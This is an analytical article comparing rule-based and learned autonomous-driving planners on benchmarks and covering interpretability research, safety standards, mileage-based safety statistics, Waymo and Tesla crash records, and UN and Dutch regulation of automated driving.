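| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 | 64 |
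| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 | 43 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 | 7 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 | 27 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 | 42 | 91 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned correction | 92 | 93 | 84 | 96 |

The best open-loop planner among these, PDM-Open, is a small network that receives no information about other road users. It predicts the human path well, but its errors build up when it drives, and in one example it left the road. IDM drives better but predicts the human path less well. It may choose a different lane from the human driver, which sharply lowers its open-loop score even if it drives safely. Cutting IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of its original value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its reactive score from 77 to 54.

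The contest averaged all three scores, so a team needed a good open-loop score to win. Dauner and colleagues therefore added a small network that corrects PDM-Closed's path only after the first two seconds. The network doubled the open-loop score without affecting how the car drove, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path. When the researchers let the network correct the whole path, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

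The benchmark suited PDM-Closed in some ways. The planner's scoring formula closely resembles nuPlan's own, and no pedestrian is ever missing from its input. It cannot change lanes, but *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that Val14 mostly covers basic driving. The result still shows that the learned planners of 2023 were worse than a rule-based planner at an easy version of the task.

### How learned planners caught up

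*CaRL* (2025), which trained a planner by reinforcement learning, still described nuPlan as a benchmark on which rules and search beat purely learned methods. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores on Val14.

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 89.87 | 82.38 |
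| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 91.21 | 85.37 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play | – | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with added rules | 94.81 | 92.96 |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed combined | 95.56 | 94.18 |

GIGAFLOW learned by driving among other simulated cars, without any of nuPlan's recordings, and scored less than two points higher than PDM-Closed. *TerraZero* (2026) reports an even higher score for its own planner, also trained only by self-play. Gaps this small are hard to interpret because papers report different scores for the same planner. *TerraZero* lists the CaRL planner at 90.60 in reactive traffic, while Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, measured 93.12. PDM-Closed's score falls between the two, so whether CaRL beats it depends on which paper's figure is used.

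Mosaic, which combines both approaches, has the highest scores in the table. At each step, it rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, then uses a written formula to choose between the rule-based proposal and the learned one. If it rejects both, the car brakes. On Val14, each planner alone caused 25 collisions, Mosaic caused 16, and Mosaic without the collision check caused 40. An engineer can read why Mosaic preferred one path, but not why the network proposed it. Waymo's validation layer has the same limit. Such scores are also weak evidence of how well the network itself performs, so *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves planners that rely heavily on added rules out of its comparison.

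Harder scenes should be a better test of whether rules generalise, but the popular Test14-hard set is biased against the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) concluded from this set that rule-based planners struggle in rare situations. *FlowDrive* (2025) reports that PDM-Closed scores 65.08 on it in non-reactive traffic, compared with 75.99 for Diffusion Planner. However, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out that the set consists of the scenes in which PDM-Closed had done worst, so PDM-Closed would be expected to score poorly on it.

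Canevaro and colleagues avoided this by converting drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, with far more pedestrians and cyclists. In non-reactive traffic, CaRL scored 72.57, PDM-Closed scored 48.07, and the three imitation-learned planners scored between 34 and 37.5. In reactive traffic, two of those three roughly matched PDM-Closed, and the third, which has added rules, beat it.

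PDM-Closed and CaRL both avoided at-fault collisions in 89 percent of scenarios with non-reactive traffic, but PDM-Closed covered only about half the distance that the human driver had covered, while CaRL covered 83 percent. Most planners stayed behind parked vehicles, while CaRL used the opposite lane to pass. PDM-Closed's design would explain its failure to pass, since all 15 of its candidate trajectories lie within a metre of the lane centre and none goes around a van. This is a limit of these particular rules, and engineers could write better ones. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a newer rule-based planner, which can change its planned route as it drives, clearly outperforms PDM-Closed.

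### Rudin's argument and the image problem

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not accept opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She warns that explaining a black box after the fact, instead of building a model that people can understand, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do serious harm. She also disputes that understandable models must be less accurate, an assumption developers often make without having tried to build a good one.

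The 2023 contest fits her argument well. Researchers had mainly compared learned planners with each other, and a twenty-year-old formula won the contest once someone tuned it properly.

One objection to Rudin's argument is that her strongest examples use tabular data. A model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again may receive an age and a number of earlier offences, and a rule can refer to both. A camera image contains millions of brightness values, which must be turned into objects such as cyclists before any rule can apply, and neural networks are the best tools for that. Rudin includes computer vision among her applications, but recognising what an image shows is a smaller task than driving through the scene.

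This reply also limits what results on nuPlan can prove, because the benchmark gives every planner what is in effect a table of objects. PDM-Closed's results support Rudin's argument on the kind of data where it was already strongest. For a robot that starts from images, the relevant test is how well a rule-based planner drives when a neural network has filled in the table and made some mistakes.

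In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced UniAD's learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. He left UniAD's perception unchanged and gave the planners its detected objects, forecasts and road outlines. He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that redraws recorded streets as camera images and adds other cars. Nine planners scored higher than UniAD's and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the car's movement along it. Look had not tuned any of the planners on HUGSIM, which makes the result more convincing, though the best of sixteen scores is probably a little lucky.

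Swapping planners is also useful for debugging. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception network. Look concludes that UniAD's planner was at fault in those 31 crashes. This is persuasive, although the two cars' camera images differ once their paths diverge. The other 151 crashes remain unexplained because either the perception network or the textbook planner may have failed.

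UniAD dates from 2023, and some newer learned models are stronger. WA-JEPA, for example, scored 44.9 on the same HUGSIM scenarios. On NAVSIM, *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5 for its end-to-end model and 89.1 for PDM-Closed, even though PDM-Closed had perfect information about the scene. The order may be different in harder scenes. A March 2026 leaderboard in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) has PDM-Closed first on NAVSIM's difficult set with 56.6, closely followed by a learned model. *CLOVER* reports 48.3 for its own model on that set, but the 48.3 and 56.6 may come from different versions of the scoring.

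Knowing the true positions of objects seems to help a planner less than one might expect. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the best learned planner with true object positions scored 87.9 on NAVSIM, and the best end-to-end model in the comparison scored 84.0. If perception errors lower the score by only about four points, they are not a strong reason to abandon a readable planner, at least in scenes like these.

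### Training a network to form clearer features

Another way to build in interpretability is to keep the end-to-end network but change how it is trained, as Mona Mirzaie and Bodo Rosenhahn did in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They started from TCP, an imitation-trained model that drives in the CARLA simulator with one front camera. Its image layers produce feature maps, which show where in the image each feature responds. When several maps respond to the same place, it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

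Their additional training term rewards the maps for responding to different places:

L = − Σᵢⱼ maxₗ ŝˡᵢⱼ

Here ŝˡᵢⱼ is the response of map l at position (i, j), scaled so that the responses of the most active map add up to 1. The sum includes only the strongest map's response at each position. If two equally active maps both respond only to the cyclist, the sum is 1, but if one responds to the cyclist and the other to the van, the sum is 2 and the loss is lower.

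On a set of CARLA test routes, the average driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9, and route completion rose from 88 to 98 percent. On the public CARLA leaderboard, the new model scored 70.7, compared with 58.6 for the researchers' own copy of TCP. Its infraction score was 0.75, where 1.0 means no infractions. That was worse than four of the five rivals in the comparison, although the paper's abstract presents lower infraction scores than the leading entries as an achievement. The model completed more of its routes than any of the five rivals, which gave it more chances to break a rule.

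The improvement is uncertain because copies of the same model differ by more than the claimed gain. The original TCP paper reported a score of 69, while another group's copy scored 48. The result also depends on how heavily training weighs the new term. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried six weights, and four of them gave average scores below plain TCP's 53.1. The scores showed no clear pattern as the weight changed, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs, as Codevilla and colleagues found with random seeds.

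To measure interpretability, the researchers made a heat map of the last image layer, kept its brightest parts and compared these with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. With G for the area inside the boxes and S for the highlighted area, two of the measures are

coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

precision = |G ∩ S| / |S|

In one town, coverage rose from 0.09 to 0.30 but precision stayed at 0.02, so the highlighted area must have become roughly three times as large. A heat map that highlighted the whole image would have perfect coverage. The overlap divided by the combined area also stayed at 0.02. The researchers argue that the objects fill only a small part of each image and that the model rightly uses other things too. Its heat maps did overlap much more with the road.

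None of these measures tests whether the steering depends on a highlighted object or whether a person can predict what the car will do. The study is fair evidence that the extra training term can improve driving. It provides little evidence that the model became easier to understand, so it can't show that interpretability came without a trade-off.

Restricting a planner's input may help it for reasons unrelated to readability. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compressed the grid of features that their planner receives. Its success rate in CARLA rose from 36 to 57 percent, while its open-loop error hardly changed. They suspect that the detailed grid had let the planner memorise landmarks. Compressing the grid a little further reduced success to 41 percent. These results complicate the lesson of PARA-Drive,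 whose planner did much worse with boxes than with feature vectors, because they suggest that too much information can also hurt a planner.

### Four costs of readability

Arguments about the drawbacks of readability often combine its effects on driving score, computing time, labelling effort and the ability to improve with more data. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

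The effect of readability on driving score is the best studied. Among planners that receive a list of objects, those with written rules scored a point or two lower than learned ones on ordinary streets and far lower on the crowded German ones, mainly because the car made too little progress. Making learned planners more readable has reduced measured scores even less, if at all. CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the planner it wrapped, and Motzkus and Bernhard raised a model's score by switching off three features. But both methods leave much of the planner unexplained, so these scores may reflect the effect of only partial readability.

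Computing time depends on the method. PDM-Closed needed 91 milliseconds per plan, twice as long as PlanCNN, because it simulates 15 paths. Without the sideways options, it needed 55 milliseconds. In tests by Le Large and colleagues, however, it took slightly less time per scenario than FlowDrive*, which needed a graphics processor. The extra term in Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's training adds no computation while the car is driving, but readable side outputs can. Holtz and colleagues removed all of theirs except object detection because the others slowed the system down without clearly improving its driving.

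None of these studies measured labelling effort in hours or money. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that large end-to-end models can learn from signals such as a driver taking over, without people labelling every image. That is plausible, and methods that add names or reasons, such as CW-Net and Alpamayo, need extra labels. A rule-based planner needs no labels itself, but it depends on a perception network that does, and on engineers to tune its settings. A planner trained by self-play needs no recordings of human driving, but it still needs a source for its list of objects.

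The ability to improve with more data may matter most to a company with a large fleet. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained a driving network on different numbers of maps. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 with 10 maps to 0.87 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 50,000. Holtz and colleagues also report large gains from more data for their end-to-end model. PDM-Closed has only a few settings, so more recordings would hardly improve it until an engineer wrote new rules.

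This is a disadvantage of hand-written rules, but it may not apply to learned planners that people can read. Researchers could test this by training a planner with a concept layer and one without it on a tenth of the data, then half, then all of it, which none of these studies did. If the readable planner improved as much with more data, the usual argument for opaque models would be much weaker. If it fell behind, the likely reason would be its fixed list of concepts.

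## Approving a model whose decisions cannot be read

The planners that companies put on the road today are at least partly unreadable, and somebody has to decide whether they are safe enough. In Europe, an approval authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. Both decisions depend on evidence about how the car will drive, and engineers have traditionally drawn much of it from the car's design.

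### Requirements with no matching part

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, engineers derive requirements from hazards, assign each requirement to a part of the design, and test that part against it. For example, if a car must leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room, a modular system's perception might be required to detect cyclists 60 metres away, and its planner to reject any path that passes within 1.5 metres of them. The engineers then know which part to repair when a test fails and which requirements to test again when they change a part.

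An end-to-end model has no part dedicated to the 1.5-metre margin. Engineers can still test the whole car against the requirement, but they cannot assign the smaller requirements to separate parts. Some routine checks also lose their value. Programmers measure how many lines of a program their tests have run, because a line that has never run may hide a fault. A single camera image runs practically every line of a neural network's code, so a perfect result does not show whether the car will give cyclists enough room.

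The list of requirements is also hard to write. Tesla turned to training because its programmers could not write down when a car may cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. If they could write a complete requirement for this, they would need a network less. A car can also cause harm when nothing in it has broken, such as when glare blinds a working camera. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings, but it doesn't give engineers a way to trace them through a network's weights.

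### What a safety case asks for instead

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products. Koopman, who criticized Waymo's school bus diagnosis, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, in which the company states its claims about safety, argues for them and supplies evidence. It lists hazards and pitfalls that the company must address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. The company must also get an independent assessment and keep checking its assumptions after release.

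ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, show that the data suit those requirements, test the trained model and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This moves some of the tracing from the code to the data. A requirement to detect cyclists at dusk becomes, in part, a requirement for enough correctly labelled recordings of cyclists at dusk. Engineers can check whether they have those recordings, but having them doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to respond to the cyclist instead of the painted cycle lane.

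A company could argue that its car passes cyclists safely without explaining why the planner chose any particular path. It might claim that the planner nearly always leaves enough room and that a validation layer rejects the paths that don't. Its evidence could include closed-loop tests, a trial in which engineers feed bad paths to the validation layer, and a count of the fleet's near misses.

An explanation can reveal an error in a safety case based on observed behaviour. Motional's test car stopped for a cyclist every time, but only because a rule-based backup overrode the planner. A safety case that relied on those stops would have listed both the planner and the backup as working defences, when only the backup worked.

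### How many miles would be enough

A company could also let the car's record speak for it. Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore

r ≤ 3 / n

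In the United States, about 1.2 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need

n = 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

without a death, if each death counts as a separate event. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than eleven years. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two would raise it to about 525 million. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an earlier death rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles.

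That only shows that the fleet is no worse than average. If its true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would typically take more than 5 billion miles to show that it was safer at all, because chance can easily produce a difference that small.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet's safety can be judged on them sooner. If human drivers had an injury crash every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet was no worse. Near misses are more common still. A European Commission paper, as summarised by the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, tested two warning signs on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88 percent of the time, and the time left before a collision would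 do so about 83 percent of the time. Both measures are useful for monitoring a fleet, but they might miss faults that human drivers seldom have, and a robotaxi can illegally pass a stopped school bus without coming close to anything.

### When the miles no longer count

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but retraining can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound for that version is 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate. To include the miles driven by earlier versions, the company needs reason to believe that the new one is no worse. It can show which lines of hand-written code stayed the same, but for a retrained network it depends on regression tests. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its cars to drive past school buses,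 shows that a new version can be worse.

The rate can also depend on where the cars drive. The national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets. A fleet that drives only in cities should therefore beat that average even if it is no safer than the human drivers around it. Good results in Phoenix also don't show how a car will handle snow in Minneapolis.

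When a human supervises the car, the safety record measures the driver and the software together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car crashes once every million miles, but without the driver it would crash every 10,000 miles. Improving the software can make the combined record worse if the driver becomes less attentive. If errors become half as frequent but the driver misses four in 100, the car crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

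### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has the better evidence, because nobody sits at the wheel to correct its cars. By August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles. Average human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, which is too few to support a firm comparison. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate of about 1.2. A count of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars can also include deaths that are little evidence of how the cars drive. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

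The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The researchers have an interest in the result, but differences this large would remain even if the study were considerably biased. The results support the conclusion that Waymo's cars injured far fewer people than human drivers would have in those cities, and the researchers could reach it without explaining any of the cars' decisions.

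The same figures can't show whether the next release will be safe or whether the car will drive safely in a new city. Waymo applies the twelve criteria it describes in *Safe to Deploy* before it installs safety-relevant updates, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. They cover whether the car meets its stated requirements, how well it performs where it will be used, whether Waymo has reduced the known risks, and whether its monitoring can catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board then take part in the decision. After release, Waymo checks its predictions against the crash data.

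This is a sensible way to handle retraining, because it combines several kinds of evidence about a version that has hardly driven yet. But Waymo's own staff decide whether the criteria are met, and Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make this case. The release that led to the school bus violations presumably passed the review. An injury count would not have revealed that fault either, since none of the violations Waymo reported in its recall caused a collision.

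### Tesla's supervised record

Tesla's statistics describe Full Self-Driving with a person watching the road. According to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla's finance chief called a car using the system "10x safer" than one with a human driver. Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Drawing on a Reuters investigation, the senators object to four choices behind such figures.

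Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with national data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a Tesla as safe as the average car would look twice as safe. Tesla could have used federal data on airbag crashes. It also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.

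The third choice is how to decide whether the system or the driver was driving. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the system heads for a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla's count leaves the crash out. But the longer window includes some crashes that the driver alone caused. Tesla also relies on data that its cars transmit automatically, so it can miss a severe crash that destroys the transmitting equipment.

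All four choices make the system look safer than it is. The letter doesn't estimate by how much, so it undermines Tesla's figures but doesn't show that the system is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Former Tesla data labellers also described videos in which cars nearly struck children. Their accounts don't establish how often this happens, but they include near misses, which a count of airbag deployments leaves out.

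A fairer comparison would use the same Tesla models on similar roads with the system on and off, and count the same kind of crash. Drivers may switch it on in easy conditions, so the comparison would have to allow for that. A lower crash rate with the system on would support the claim that people drive more safely with it than without it. It would not show how the software performs unsupervised, which is the evidence needed for a driverless Tesla taxi service.

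Outsiders can't make the comparison themselves because NHTSA collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. The senators want NHTSA to require this. NHTSA recently described its reporting programme as an early warning of defects and said it was not designed for comparing companies. Crash reports can give early warning of defects without mileage, as the investigations of Tesla and comma.ai show, but they aren't enough to confirm or refute a claim about crash rates.

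### The United Nations rules for automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, at least under set conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains why there are two versions. The first is a regulation for the EU, Japan and other places where an authority approves vehicles before sale. An approval in one participating country counts in the others. The second is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, where each country decides whether to put it into national law.

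The regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a shorter estimate of about a month.

The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must support this with a safety case and have an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible. After release, it must monitor its cars and report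 serious events, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

None of these duties requires the manufacturer to explain why a network chose a particular path. The rules also contain few fixed tests. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense because manufacturers could train a model to pass a published set of tests, and no set could cover every road. The approach also lets an authority treat a modular system and an end-to-end model alike.

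Consumer Reports (2026) supports much of this approach but told NHTSA that without objective criteria for the human benchmark, nobody can determine whether a car meets it. The organisation also warned that a safety case without independent review could become a "documentation exercise". That warning applies especially to the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA has not adopted the template as a binding rule. It is preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

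Even an independent reviewer will sometimes have no set way to check a requirement. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, the United Kingdom pointed out that the new regulation does not provide for assessing some of its requirements. In another, the UK and its approval authority considered approving a driving system separately from the car, but noted that the supplier might withhold information. A manufacturer that buys its driving model could then rely on the supplier's approval. If such a car crashed, the manufacturer might be unable to investigate the model, though the supplier could at least experiment on it.

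### Whether end-to-end models need rules of their own

Japan raised this question in a paper for the same October meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan sees flexible driving and less need for detailed maps as advantages of end-to-end models. But it is concerned that people can see little of how the models decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators have trouble finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying the key issues, then discussing them along with possible requirements for such models, and then considering specific amendments to the rules.

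Reproducing a failure is the easiest of these problems to solve, as long as investigators have the exact software version and the network's full input. A recorder that stores only the car's speed, its braking and whether the system was on would not be enough. Requiring companies to keep the full input from around the time of a crash would therefore help investigators more than demanding an explanation, because a company could meet that demand with a plausible sentence like Alpamayo's. An authority could also easily check whether the company had kept the input.

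The Netherlands has proposed regulating the company's procedures instead. The proposed "AI management system" would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal aims to avoid special tests for each AI product and a new approval for every updated model. That would spare authorities much work, since companies may update their models every few weeks. But a newly retrained model has been driven the least, so the company's change control would have to catch any new fault. The authority would check only that the company had followed its procedures.

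The group responsible for the rules expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to its mandate on GlobalAutoRegs.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

These new rules don't apply to Full Self-Driving as Tesla sells it to owners, because a person supervises it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and have to watch both the road and the system. The regulation also has annexes on physical tests and on judging whether virtual tests are credible. It relies on the driver to correct the network's errors, including those nobody can explain.

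Because RDW sealed its review, the public doesn't know how it weighed the evidence. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that Tesla gave RDW its self-published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW replied that Tesla had not provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The flaws in the statistics would matter less if RDW relied mainly on its own tests, which it may have done. Publishing the results of those tests would help outsiders more than explaining the network would.

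The authority can also limit what the car does without knowing how the network decides. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026, at Tesla's request, RDW approved changes that lowered the system's maximum speed from 50 to 10 percent above the speed limit. Where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the maximum falls from 75 to 55. Anyone can check such a cap with a test drive, provided that the car has the correct limit.

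The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects to extending the approval across the EU. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complains that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's decision. The countries may vote on December 15, 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

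On December 1, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that RDW had recorded no incidents with the system that required the regulator to intervene. That is mildly reassuring after almost eight months on Dutch roads. Crashes may still have occurred, though, and without the distance driven, we can't tell whether the cars crashed less often than others.
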